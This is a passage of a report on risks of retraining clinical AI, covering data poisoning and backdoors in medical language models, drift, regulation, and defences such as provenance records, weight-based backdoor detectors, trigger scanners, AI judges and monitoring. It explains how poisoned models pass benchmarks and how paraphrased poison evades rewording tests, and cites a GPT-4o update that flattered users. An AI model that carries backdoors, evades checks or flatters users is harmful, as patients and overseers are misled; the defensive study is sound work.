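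The work cited for vision transformers, a newer type of medical imaging model, is *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2018), which predates them. In that study, the attacker takes a finished model, constructs their own inputs and retrains part of the model without using the original training data. Four of the five models tested recognised faces, speech, ages or the attitude of sentences, and the fifth steered a car.

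The scheduling scenario relies on *SleeperNets*, in which Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024) attacked systems that learn by trial and error to play video games, navigate, drive or trade shares. They changed less than 0.05% of what a system observed during training, but assumed the attacker had already broken into the computer running the training. The insider in the hospital scenarios can't do that. The attackers in the two imaging studies also had far more control than a technician who can only upload files.

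Only Souly and colleagues varied the amount of clean data widely enough to support the claim that a backdoor takes a roughly constant number of poisoned records, and they tested models with no clinical role. A few hundred records is therefore a sensible planning figure for a backdoor in a language model that learns from written examples. It is not an established threshold for clinical AI in general, and the feedback experiments suggest that poisoning some kinds of training takes many more records.

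### Known incidents

Searches of journals and news reports up to December 2026 found no confirmed case of anyone poisoning a clinical language model, and none in which retraining such a model was shown to have harmed a patient. Abtahi and colleagues say that their scenarios do not describe documented incidents. In October 2026, Goh and colleagues called the clinical stakes "not theoretical", but their evidence is the laboratory experiment by Alber and colleagues with false medical articles.

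The lack of known cases is only weak evidence of safety. Public searches don't reach hospitals' internal safety reports, vendors' error logs or confidential legal settlements, and they can miss reports in languages other than English. A successful attack would also look like ordinary error. If the model's summary leaves out an allergy, the hospital may record that the doctor failed to check the chart and never examine the training data.

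The best-known failure of a deployed clinical model involved drift. In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off an Epic model that warned staff about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, because the model was raising false alarms. COVID-19 had changed which patients were in the hospital and what a fever was likely to indicate. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, a 2021 letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine* by Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, describes the case.

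Suppose, for example, that 20 of every 100 patients with fever had bacterial sepsis before the pandemic. If 300 more patients then arrive with fevers caused by the virus, the share with bacterial sepsis falls from 20% to 5%, but the model still treats fever as the stronger warning sign it was before. This is concept drift in a risk-prediction model, not the result of data poisoning or damage from retraining.

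The failure was also easier to catch because staff notice too many alarms, whereas missed cases trigger none. The hospital had a committee with the authority to switch the model off, and the committee's chair co-wrote the letter. At a hospital without such a committee, the same failure might have lasted longer and never become public.

A change to other equipment can have a similar effect. Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models*, describe an evaluation of an imaging model for breast cancer screening. After a software update to the mammography machines, the share of women the model would have called back for more tests tripled. The model had not changed, so an investigator who checked only its update history would not have found the cause.

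In an example from outside medicine, OpenAI withdrew a new version of GPT-4o in April 2025, within days of its release, because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company said the update had done well in automated tests and user trials. No attacker was involved, but according to the company, a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed to the behavior. Hospitals that train models on clinicians' ratings could face the same problem, since doctors may rate a draft highly because it agrees with them or is quick to sign.

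### What US rules would reveal

US device law requires manufacturers to report to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury. They must also report malfunctions that would be likely to cause such harm if repeated. The usual deadline is 30 days. Hospitals must report deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer, within ten working days. The FDA publishes many of these reports in a searchable database.

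The duty to report begins only when someone suspects the device. Silent degradation may never raise suspicion, because each error looks like an isolated mistake and the pattern appears only across many patients. Even a good report is more likely to describe a wrong output than its cause, so the manufacturer would still have to work out whether drift, forgetting or falsified data was responsible.

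In a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer tells the FDA which changes it expects to make, how it will test them and how it will reverse an update that makes performance worse. Once the agency has approved the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time. The process creates a record of what changed and when, which investigators would need after an incident. But the plan relies on the manufacturer's own tests, and the test data may contain the same false records as the training data.

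Rotalinti and colleagues, whose working group met at the UK's medicines and devices regulator, explain that manufacturers are mainly responsible for monitoring models. Regulators usually rely on audits and reports rather than continuous monitoring. Abtahi and colleagues object that the FDA's rules concentrate on drift and do not require manufacturers to test whether a model resists poisoning. They want the approval process to include such tests.

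### Models outside the device rules

Many clinical language models are not medical devices under US law. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes software for administrative work and, under certain conditions, for keeping patient records. It also excludes some software that advises health professionals, provided they can review the basis for a recommendation and don't have to rely mainly on the software. Most tools that draft notes, suggest billing codes or predict insurance denials are therefore not regulated as devices. The device rules generally apply to software that analyses medical images, and the exclusion for advice to professionals does not cover advice to patients.

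Countries differ on which tools count as medical devices. Under NHS England's guidance on note-drafting tools, plain transcription probably falls outside the device rules, but a product that uses generative AI to summarise the consultation is likely to be a medical device. Incidents involving the same tool could therefore require reporting in England but not in the United States.

The exclusions matter for retraining because a regulated model may learn from errors in notes written by an unregulated AI scribe. If an update makes the scribe leave out symptoms and the regulated model trained on its notes then harms a patient, the model's manufacturer has to report the harm, but no device rule requires the scribe's developer to disclose the problem with the update.

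### What the EU AI Act adds

The European Union's AI Act is more specific about retraining. Developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after sale must reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. Where appropriate, they must also take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and tampering with pretrained components. The Act does not prescribe a particular test, and Abtahi and colleagues write that it lacks specific requirements for adversarial testing of medical devices.

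The provision on feedback loops covers systems that "continue to learn", which clearly includes a model that updates itself in use. It may not cover a replacement model that a vendor trains each year on notes its previous model helped to write, although the feedback can be just as strong.

After selling a high-risk system, developers must collect and analyse data on how it performs throughout its life. Hospitals must monitor the system, tell the developer about risks and keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months. If poisoning takes 6 to 12 months to notice, a hospital that keeps logs for only six months could delete the earliest evidence before anyone looks for it.

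These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The earlier date is for uses that the Act lists separately, including emergency patient triage, and the later one for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Meanwhile, Europe's existing device law requires manufacturers to report serious incidents. A tool that only drafts notes may fall outside both sets of rules.

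### Does privacy law hide attacks?

Abtahi and colleagues argue that privacy law protects attackers as well as patients. If someone plants false records across many charts, staff can find the pattern only by comparing patients. HIPAA in the US and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in the EU restrict how hospitals use identifiable records, and many hospitals avoid large-scale searches for anomalies because they fear breaking the rules. Federated learning is designed to hide each hospital's records from the others, so the coordinator can't read the notes behind a suspicious update. Under discrimination law, hospitals also can't simply turn away patients whose visits look suspicious.

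Much of the argument against this view comes from the same paper. Abtahi and colleagues acknowledge that both laws allow hospitals to process data for their own operations or for legitimate security purposes. They describe the obstacles as operational hurdles rather than insurmountable legal barriers. A hospital would have to document its reasons and set up a formal monitoring programme. That takes time and money, but a hospital that trains its own model already needs procedures for using patient records.

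The GDPR's rule on automated decisions protects people from significant decisions that a computer makes about them without human involvement. A program that holds back an unusual note from a training set until someone has read it makes no decision about the patient's care. Checking the training data is therefore easier to justify than screening patients when they arrive, which the scenario about falsified visits would seem to require.

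Privacy and data protection law can require monitoring. HIPAA's security rule requires hospitals to protect electronic records from improper alteration and to review logs of system activity regularly. The UK data protection regulator expects organisations to keep AI systems statistically accurate after deployment. Rotalinti and colleagues explain that the regulator also treats drift as a possible cause of unfair use of personal data.

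Privacy law is most likely to hide an attack when detecting it requires comparing records between institutions. If an attacker places 20 false notes in each of ten hospitals, each hospital may see too few to recognise a pattern, and the hospitals would need a legal agreement before they could compare records. Within one hospital, the law allows considerable freedom to search for false notes, so caution or a shortage of staff is a more likely reason than the law for not looking.

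## Checks before a retrained model is released

A hospital can check its notes before training, the model after training, and the model's answers before clinicians rely on them. Checking only the notes isn't enough, because clean notes don't prevent forgetting or reliably remove a backdoor that came with the base model.

### Where each note came from

An origin record lists who wrote a note, what software they used and what anyone changed later. *AI Data Security* (2025), by the NSA, the FBI and other US, British, Australian and New Zealand agencies, recommends keeping this history in a log that staff can add to but can't alter. It also recommends that anyone who revises training data sign the revision digitally, and that files be hashed. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing even one character of the file changes the code. If a file's hash just before training differs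 from its hash at export, the file has changed in between.

A hash doesn't protect against a false note that was already in the record at export. A signature identifies the person responsible for a note but doesn't show that the note is true.

The NSA considers validation necessary each time new data or user feedback enters a model, which would include edits by clinicians if a tool learns from them. If a hospital starts from another developer's model, that developer should certify that the training data contained nothing known to be compromised. This certificate gives only limited assurance, because the developer may have collected false web pages without noticing.

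Origin records also let a hospital limit how much any one person contributes. In the earlier example, 100 of the 120 notes about a rare drug contained the same false claim. If all 100 came from one account and the hospital used at most ten notes per author on any drug, the false share would fall from 83% to 33%. A limit on each author's share of the whole archive would hardly help, because 100 notes are 0.2% of the archive's 50,000. But a single specialist may write most of the genuine notes about a rare disease, and a strict limit would discard the best examples. It is safer to use the limit to choose which notes a second person should read. An attacker could still stay below the limit by using several accounts.

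### Marking AI-written notes

HL7, an organisation that sets standards for exchanging health records, has published *AI Transparency on FHIR* for trial use. It is a labelling method for FHIR, HL7's standard format for health data. Software must label every record that AI helped to produce or change. It can also record the model's name and version, the model's instructions and the person who reviewed the output, but this is optional.

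The label for AI-assisted notes is the same whether a model drafted the whole note or suggested one diagnosis code, although software can also label individual parts of a record. It doesn't indicate whether a clinician checked the text. A hospital that excluded every labelled note from retraining could lose most of its recent records, including carefully corrected ones. It could instead use the labels to measure the share of AI-assisted notes in the retraining data and keep that share below a limit.

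HL7 does not define how software should determine that AI was involved. If a doctor pastes in text from ChatGPT, the note will probably have no label, so a hospital can't assume that people wrote all its unlabelled notes.

Shih proposes a stricter system, the Data Purity Standard, which nobody has tested. Every AI-assisted entry would carry a tamper-evident mark, which developers would use to filter AI text out of later training sets. Hospitals would also keep "Human Vaults", separate archives of final documents that clinicians wrote without generative AI, such as pathology reports and signed discharge summaries. A committee would audit the vaults and control access to them.

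The mark could be a code attached to the note or a watermark in the wording. In one type of watermark, the software secretly prefers half of the possible words at each step. Suppose the drafting model chooses preferred words 65% of the time. A 200-word draft would contain about 130 of them, compared with 100 expected by chance. The standard deviation is:

√(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 7.1

The draft scores 4.2 standard deviations above chance, which a note written by a person would almost never reach. If a physician rewrites half of the words, the expected count falls to 115, or 2.1 standard deviations above chance, and about 2% of ordinary notes would score that high. In the experiment by He and colleagues, physicians' edits amounted to more than half of the text even for the best model, so correcting a note could easily remove a watermark in the wording. An attached code survives editing but may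 be lost when someone copies the text into another system.

Shih acknowledges several drawbacks. Hospitals would have to rebuild old record systems and make them compatible. Filtering out AI-assisted notes would leave less training data, and old notes could preserve past discrimination unless staff check which patients the notes cover. Busy physicians might also approve documents for the vault without reading them properly.

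The vaults could help against model collapse, but they would do little against data poisoning, because a false note typed by a person would qualify for inclusion. They would also become harder to fill with recent notes as more clinicians use AI. A modest set of human-written notes reserved for testing would cost less, and it would reveal the kind of failure seen in the X-ray experiment, where a collapsed model looked nearly perfect when tested on its own output.

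### Looking for false notes

Some bad notes stand out by their wording. To find near-duplicates, software can split each note into overlapping five-word sequences and compare two notes as follows:

similarity = (sequences in both notes) / (different sequences in either note)

If two notes each contain 200 different text sequences and share 150, they have 250 between them, so their similarity is 150/250, or 60%. Comparing notes this way finds text that clinicians copied from earlier notes, as well as false notes made from one template. But if an attacker has a language model word the same false claim in 100 different ways, the similarity would be low.

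Outlier screening flags notes that are unlike the others, for example because a model gives them an unusually high perplexity. It can find garbled exports and strange trigger phrases, but it is poor at detecting fluent falsehoods, and it also flags notes about rare diseases. A hospital that automatically deleted the most unusual 1% of its notes could lose every example of a disease that appears in 1 of 1,000 notes.

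People who check the notes by reading them can miss falsified ones. *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports a test in which two PhD candidates in medicine looked for falsified texts among 200. Their average F1 was 0.486 when 20 texts were false and 0.087 when two were. A reader who flagged 21 texts and found one of the two false ones would score 0.087. The attackers had written the false texts for a retrieval system rather than for retraining, and two volunteers are too few to show how well experienced specialists would do.

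A hospital could ask a language model to do the reading instead. Mahmud Omar and colleagues tested something close to this in *The Lancet Digital Health* (2026). According to *accessing llm vulnerability to medical misinformation*, physicians inserted one false recommendation into each of a set of real discharge notes, and the team asked models to identify any incorrect or invented medical content. One note advised patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk. Mount Sinai's press release *Can Medical AI Lie?* gives the number of models as nine, but University of Nebraska Medical Center's *Large language models and misinformation* and Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) give it as 20.

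Dennstädt reports in *Medical False Statements* that the models accepted false advice in 46.1% of cases when it was in a discharge note, but in 8.9% when it came from Reddit. They accepted it more often when the prompt added that a senior clinician had confirmed it. This is a serious weakness in a tool for screening hospital records, which are all written in a clinical style. However, the Reddit myths were different claims and may have been easier to recognise, so style may not explain the whole gap.

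GPT-4o accepted 10.6% of the false statements across all sources, while a small Gemma model accepted more than 60%. Models fine-tuned for medicine did consistently worse than general ones, so medical fine-tuning alone isn't a good reason for a hospital to choose a screening model. One medical model accepted none of the false statements, but only because it refused to answer almost every question. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the best models of late 2026 would probably miss fewer errors.

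A model that screens notes for errors can flag accurate notes as well as miss false ones. Suppose 100 of 50,000 notes are false, and the model catches 54 of them but also flags 2% of the accurate notes. Staff would have to read 1,052 notes, of which about 5% are false. At two minutes each, that would take 35 hours, which is feasible, but 46 false notes would remain. If all 100 notes contain the same false claim, the model is likely to catch nearly all of them or almost none, because it will usually classify the same claim the same way.

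Yang and colleagues report an even worse result, with GPT-4 less than 1% accurate at telling their normal answers from the harmful ones. This figure is probably the share of harmful answers that GPT-4 recognised, since guessing would be about 50% accurate if there were equal numbers of each. GPT-4 had also written the answers, so it may have been a particularly poor judge of them.

### What medical benchmarks miss

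Developers usually test a new model on benchmarks first, but a poisoned model can still score well. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, the benchmarks that did not detect the poisoning included medical exam questions, questions about research papers and general language tests.

An attack on a few subjects can easily go unnoticed in an average score. MedQA's test set has 1,273 exam questions. Suppose 13 of them concern the subject under attack, and a model that normally answers 60% of questions correctly gets all 13 wrong. It loses about eight correct answers, so its score falls by 0.6 percentage points. That is less than the standard error, a measure of how much the score varies by chance, which is about 1.4 points. The poisoned models were also small, and small models may score so close to guessing on medical exams that their scores can't fall much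 further.

Yang and colleagues tested a much stronger model, GPT-4o, after fine-tuning it on either normal or harmful answers. They concluded that the poisoned models performed as well as the clean ones. The table shows accuracy with standard errors in brackets. The last column, calculated for this report, divides the change by its standard error.

| Subject of fine-tuning | Benchmark | Clean | Poisoned | Change in standard errors |
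| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vaccine | MedQA | 81.93% (1.08) | 78.87% (1.15) | −1.9 |
| Vaccine | MedMCQA | 73.58% (0.68) | 69.88% (0.72) | −3.7 |
| Vaccine | PubMedQA | 64.30% (1.52) | 62.30% (1.53) | −0.9 |
| Drugs | MedQA | 80.83% (1.10) | 80.20% (1.12) | −0.4 |
| Drugs | MedMCQA | 73.06% (0.69) | 71.72% (0.70) | −1.4 |
| Drugs | PubMedQA | 67.70% (1.46) | 61.20% (1.52) | −3.1 |
| Tests | MedQA | 80.20% (1.12) | 81.46% (1.09) | +0.8 |
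| Tests | MedMCQA | 72.36% (0.68) | 72.70% (0.69) | +0.4 |
| Tests | PubMedQA | 61.60% (1.54) | 64.30% (1.51) | +1.3 |

For the vaccine model on MedMCQA, the calculation is:

3.70 / √(0.68² + 0.72²) = 3.70 / 0.99 ≈ 3.7

Two of the nine changes are large enough that they are unlikely to be due to chance in which questions were chosen, so the benchmarks did detect a difference between the models. If the models were equally good, a change as large as the smaller of the two would occur in only about 1 in 500 comparisons.

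The fall on PubMedQA is weak evidence of poisoning, because the three clean models range from 61.60% to 67.70% and the poisoned drug model's 61.20% is just below that range. Without a clean model trained on the same task, a hospital would have no reason to suspect the drug model. On MedMCQA, the clean models all score between 72.36% and 73.58%, so the vaccine model's 69.88% stands out. But forgetting could produce the same fall, so the score alone doesn't identify the cause. The poisoned models were also trained only on harmful answers, and a smaller proportion would probably have changed the scores less.

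### Weights and rewording

Poisoning can leave traces in a model's weights. Yang and colleagues trained LoRA adapters for Llama 3.3 on data in which 0%, 50% or 100% of the answers were harmful, then compared the largest absolute values in the adapters' two matrices, A and B. These values tended to increase with the share of harmful answers, especially in B.

A single adapter is hard to judge by the size of its weights because nobody knows how large they should be. A hospital could compare it with last year's adapter if both used the same base model, settings and amount of data. Even then, large weights might not mean that the new data contained harmful answers, because a new guideline that contradicts the model's earlier training data could have the same effect.

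Two later methods use examples of poisoned and clean adapters to learn to tell them apart. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, calculated five statistics for each of four parts of an adapter. A simple classifier using these 20 numbers correctly identified every new adapter as poisoned or clean for three small models. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports perfect separation with a single statistic, but developers must recalibrate it for each base model. Both methods depend on known examples, so they could miss a new kind of attack. Neither examines the base model's weights, where poison from pretraining would be.

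In the same work on token-level generalisation, researchers trained a backdoor on one reference to an internet standard. Any reference to a standard in that series then set it off, but references to other organisations' standards did not. A tester may therefore be able to set off a backdoor by trying many kinds of phrase, without knowing the exact trigger. This approach has limits, because in earlier experiments by Souly and colleagues, further training on clean data taught models to ignore phrases that merely resembled the trigger.

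Yang and colleagues also tried to repair a poisoned model by shrinking its adapter weights with this formula:

new x = x × (1 − αe^(−x))

Here x is a weight and α sets the strength. The method worked best for unnecessary X-rays, where the attack success rate fell from 100% to 72%, and less well on tasks that were easier to attack. With α = 0.004, the formula shrinks a weight of 0.01 by 0.40% and a weight of 1 by only 0.15%, although the paper describes it as shrinking large values more than small ones. The published formula may contain a misprint, so another team should check the code before relying on the method.

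Rewording the input was more effective. The team had GPT-4o paraphrase each prompt before testing the poisoned models, which lowered the attack success rate of fine-tuned GPT-4o by an average of 42.65% and that of Llama 3.3 by 16.87%. This is probably because the training examples for each task all used the same question, so the poisoned behavior partly depended on that exact wording. A hospital could check a retrained model by asking each question in several ways and looking for answers that change. Some changes are harmless, so it would have to compare the results with those of a model it trusts.

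Consistent answers on this test are weak evidence that a model is clean, because an attacker can defeat the test by paraphrasing the training examples too. When Yang and colleagues did so, rewording lowered the attack success rate on GPT-4o by only 10.46% and raised it on Llama 3.3 by 1.08%.

### Comparing answers with a knowledge graph

A knowledge graph stores facts as triplets of two concepts and the relation between them, such as "metformin / may treat / type 2 diabetes". Alber and colleagues used one to look for harmful statements in a model's answers. The graph, called BIOS, contained 21,706 concepts and 416,302 triplets that other researchers had extracted automatically from medical papers. The supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* describes how the screen works:

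1. GPT-4 extracts the medical claims from an answer and writes each one as a triplet.
2. A small language model converts each concept and relation into a list of 768 numbers and finds the closest entries in the graph. This links "lung cancer" to "lung carcinoma". Exact matches take priority.
3. The software checks whether the matched triplet is in the graph. If it isn't, the software treats the claim as false.
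4. If the claim contains a negation, the software reverses the result. "Aspirin does not treat haemorrhagic stroke" counts as true because the graph contains no triplet in which aspirin treats it.

The screen caught 91.9% of harmful passages, and 80.3% of the passages it flagged were harmful. Together, these rates give the published F1 score of 85.7%. NYU Langone says the screen runs in near-real time on consumer-grade hardware, although the tested version relied on GPT-4 for the first step.

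The supplement also gives an accuracy of 78.1%, which makes the result look much weaker. If all these figures describe the same passages, about 71% of the passages were harmful, and the screen flagged about 56% of the harmless ones. A screen that flagged everything would have had an F1 of about 83% on those passages. Most answers in a hospital should be harmless, so nearly all alarms there would be false. For example, if 100 of 10,000 answers were harmful, the screen would catch 92 and also flag about 5,500 harmless ones.

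Most of the difficulty seems to come from applying the graph to real text. The matching step reached an F1 of 99.3% when the team tested it on triplets from the graph and false ones made by shuffling them. But real answers contain vague claims, and true statements may be missing from the graph. For example, a second graph the team tried did not link appendicitis to the operation that treats it.

The screen can catch a direct falsehood, such as a claim that a drug treats a disease it makes worse. It can't detect an omission, such as a missing allergy, because omitted information produces no triplet. It can also miss advice that is correct in general but dangerous for a particular patient, such as ibuprofen for pain in someone with kidney disease. The screen will also wrongly flag true statements about a new drug as false until someone adds them to the graph.

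Before a release, a hospital could run the screen on the old and new models' answers to the same questions. The screen would wrongly flag a similar share of harmless answers from each model, so an increase in flagged answers could indicate that the new model gives more harmful ones. But if the share of harmful answers rose from 1% to 8%, the flagged share would rise only from about 56% to 59%.

### Comparing the old and new models

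A retrained model can give a different answer to the same input. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, uses the term "update opacity" for users' inability to understand how or why an update has changed a model. He cites research in which adding training data sometimes lowered accuracy for the worst-served group of patients. Even changing the order of the training examples can produce a substantially different model. Two hospitals that update the same product on their own notes can therefore end up with different models, and testing one hospital's version doesn't establish that the other's is fit for release.

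A release test can start with a frozen set of cases that the hospital never uses for training. Different staff should control this set, so that someone who can falsify training notes can't falsify the test as well. Both models process every case. The useful numbers are the cases that only the old model gets right and those that only the new one gets right. Suppose that, of 2,000 cases, there are 30 of the first kind and 50 of the second. A simple test of the difference is:

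(50 − 30) / √(50 + 30) ≈ 2.2

The new model is probably better on average, since chance alone would rarely give a result above 2. But staff still need to read the 30 new errors, because they may all concern the same drug or group of patients. Staff must also add recent cases to the frozen set to check whether the model has learned current practice, while keeping the old cases to detect forgetting. When a guideline changes, they need to correct the old answers in the set.

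Rare conditions and patient groups need separate scores. With 50 cases and an accuracy of 90%, the 95% margin of error is about 8 percentage points. Fifty cases are therefore enough to notice a fall to 52%, as in the example from the first section, but not a fall to 85%. With 500 cases, the margin is under 3 points. If a hospital compares 40 groups and treats each result significant at the 5% level as a warning, it will get about two false warnings on average. It can retest the flagged groups on new cases before rejecting the update.

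Clinicians have to judge summaries and other free text. They should see the old and new versions in random order, without knowing which is which, so that they don't favour the update. They also need the full chart to notice omissions. The hospital can plant errors to measure how careful the reviewers are. If they find 14 of 20 planted errors, they probably miss about 30% of the real ones. If they also find 21 real errors, there are probably about 30 in total. This assumes that the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones.

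The hospital next does a shadow run, in which the new model processes current patients' records but clinicians see only the old model's output. This exposes problems that a frozen test set can't contain, such as a new note template or a broken connection to the laboratory system. The run has to last long enough for outcomes to be known, so a model that predicts 30-day readmission needs more than 30 days. A shadow run can't show how clinicians who are used to the old model's mistakes will react to the new model's mistakes, so the hospital should tell them what has changed.

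Before releasing the model, a hospital also needs to be able to restore the old one. It should keep the old weights with the software, prompts and alert thresholds used with them, and practise restoring the whole system. Staff should decide beforehand which results would make them withdraw the update. Restoring the old model doesn't remove notes already written with the new one's help. If the hospital records the model version with each note, as HL7's optional fields allow, it can find those notes and keep them out of the next training set.

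### How many cases a test needs

If a model fails in 1 of 1,000 cases, the chance that a test of n random cases includes at least one failure is:

1 − 0.999^n

For a 95% chance, n must be at least:

ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure of a kind that occurs in 1 of every 1,000 cases, a hospital needs to test the model on about 3,000 cases. That takes a month of shadow running if the hospital discharges 100 patients a day. For other rare failures, dividing 3 by the failure rate gives approximately the number of cases needed. These figures assume that reviewers recognise every failure. If they miss 30%, the hospital needs about 4,280 cases instead of 3,000.

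A single failure also doesn't show that the update caused it. If the old model fails in 1 of 1,000 cases and the new one in 2 of 1,000, a hospital would need to test each version on roughly 23,500 cases to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

Choosing test cases deliberately can greatly reduce the number needed. Suppose a model fails for one in ten patients with a disease that affects 1 in 1,000. A random test needs about 30,000 patients for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, while a test of only patients with the disease needs 29. This works only if the hospital knows which group of patients to test.

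If a backdoor's trigger appears in 1 of 100,000 notes, a random test needs about 300,000 notes for a 95% chance of including it. If the trigger appears in no notes, a model with the backdoor can pass a random test of any size. Letting the model write freely doesn't help much either. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model with a hidden obsession with Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts that the model wrote without a prompt was related to the backdoor.

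More targeted searches do better. Microsoft's *Trigger in the Haystack* scanner looks for poisoned training examples that a model has memorised, picks out phrases that recur in them and checks how the model responds to each phrase. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that always produced the same output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, that result is still compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 20%. The scanner may also miss triggers that vary or depend on context, such as a particular combination of symptoms. It uses the model's internal attention patterns, so a hospital needs access to the model's weights to run it.

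## Monitoring after release

A model that passes its release tests can still get worse later, and the hospital may not know that the model has changed. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (Kellogg, Ye and colleagues, 2025) points out that vendors may change a model's weights without telling customers. Guan and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4 took the same radiology exam twice, several months apart, and chose a different answer to 25.5% of the questions. Some answers would have changed even if the model had not, because language models choose their words partly at random.

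### What a hospital can watch

The fastest signals are the least closely connected to whether patients come to harm.

| Signal | Delay | Main bias |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inputs, such as note length or patients' ages | None | Many changes are harmless |
| Outputs, such as the share of patients flagged | None | A model can flag the usual share but choose the wrong patients |
| Clinicians' edits and ratings | Minutes to days | Busy or trusting clinicians correct less |
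| Expert review of a sample | Days to weeks | Reviewers overlook omissions, and small samples miss rare errors |
| Patient outcomes | Weeks to years | Treatment changes the outcome, and some patients go to other hospitals |

Doctors' edits to AI drafts are easy to collect but hard to interpret. If doctors changed 12% of the words last year and 6% this year, the drafts may have improved, or the doctors may be checking them less carefully.

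Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, looked for this second effect in a simulation with two commercial imaging models at two NHS trusts. In ten sessions over three months, radiographers and radiologists accepted or rejected the models' findings on randomly chosen chest X-rays. Acceptance stayed stable at one trust and rose at the other. The vendors had not updated the models, so better output is unlikely to explain the rise. The team suspects automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's answer without enough checking. Each trust had only four readers, so one or two people could have produced the trend. A hospital that sees edits decline should have experts review a random sample of the drafts that clinicians accepted.

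### Monitoring at Stanford

*Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) is one of the most detailed accounts of a hospital monitoring language models in use. It describes Stanford Medicine's ChatEHR system, which lets staff ask a model about a patient's whole record and also runs seven fixed tasks, such as finding patients who may be suitable for hospice care. The hospital monitors whether the software runs, whether its answers are right and whether anyone acts on them.

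For each fixed task, clinicians prepare a set of cases with correct answers. The hospital reruns the task on these cases whenever a vendor updates or withdraws the underlying model. Staff also periodically re-extract some of these patients' records and compare them with the stored copies. This can reveal a broken data connection or a change in documentation that they might otherwise mistake for a fault in the model.

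Open-ended questions have no prepared answers, so the team sampled 10% of conversations from September to December 2025. It split the 719 sampled summaries into claims and compared these with the patient records. The average summary contained 0.73 hallucinations (claims with no support in the record) and 1.60 inaccuracies (claims that contradicted it). In a July 2025 pilot, the averages were 0.74 and 1.75, so quality did not fall as more people used the system. Like the knowledge-graph screen, this method does not count omissions.

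Only about 5% of users gave any feedback. Of their ratings for summaries of a patient's history, 72.6% were positive, even though half of all sampled summaries contained two or more unsupported claims. Some of those errors were probably trivial, and the few users who rate answers may not be typical. Still, a hospital can't measure accuracy by user satisfaction. At Yuksel's hospital, feedback declined after the pilot, and the team concluded that it needed automated monitoring as well as user feedback.

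### Using a model as the reviewer

Clinicians can't read everything models write. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) cites one vendor's system that drafts notes for more than a million consultations a week. Developers therefore use AI judges, models that grade another model's output against written criteria.

These judges are poor at noticing omissions. In one experiment that Abou Mrad and colleagues cite, researchers gave eight judge designs a complete note and the same note with one fact removed. The judges told the two notes apart little better than chance, although they detected added and altered facts well. Telling the judges to check for completeness did not help much. Making them compare each fact in the consultation transcript with the note helped somewhat.

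A judge's error count also depends on its instructions. In an audit of three commercial note-drafting tools, changing only the instructions raised the share of suspected errors that the judge confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. A sudden rise in errors on a hospital's dashboard may therefore come from a change to the judge. Staff can check this by having the judge regrade a fixed set of notes that clinicians have already assessed. If the grades change, the judge has changed. Clinicians still need to assess recent notes, because a judge that grades the fixed set accurately may misgrade notes about new kinds of patient.

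If clinicians read only the notes a judge flags, they never see the errors it misses. Suppose a judge passes 9,900 of 10,000 notes, and clinicians read 300 of these at random without finding an error. The true error rate among the passed notes could still be as high as 1%, or 99 notes with errors. The clinicians should read the notes without knowing the judge's verdict, because it could sway them. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a mammography study in which wrong suggestions from an AI roughly halved the accuracy of experienced radiologists.

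A judge can do more damage if developers also use its scores to retrain the model or choose between versions, because the model may then make more of the errors that the judge misses while its scores improve. This is a reason for caution about results like those of the software company Canvas Medical, which tested seven versions of its note-drafting tool and raised the median score from 84% to 95%. Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians*, report this as evidence that continuous monitoring works. Monitoring may well have improved the notes, but a score that helps decide which changes to release is likely to rise more than quality does.

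### When to raise an alarm

Error rates vary from week to week even when nothing is wrong. According to *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, a control chart is meant to separate this ordinary variation from variation with a specific cause, without too many false alarms or too long a delay.

Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, argue that hospitals should use formal tests with known error rates. They cite a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA had a plan for monitoring after release. They want one test for changes in the data and another for changes in performance. The second starts from the assumption that:

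performance before − performance now ≤ τ

Here τ is the largest loss the hospital will tolerate. If τ is two percentage points, the test raises an alarm only when the data give strong evidence of a larger loss.

Dolin and colleagues exclude large language models because they consider monitoring unsolved even for models that predict a diagnosis or a risk. Their tests would work for a language model that predicts readmission, but for one that writes summaries, someone must first judge whether each summary is acceptable, which takes the most work.

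A hospital that runs a separate test every week at the 5% significance level has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year (1 − 0.95^52). These tests can also miss a small, steady rise in errors, because no single week looks unusual.

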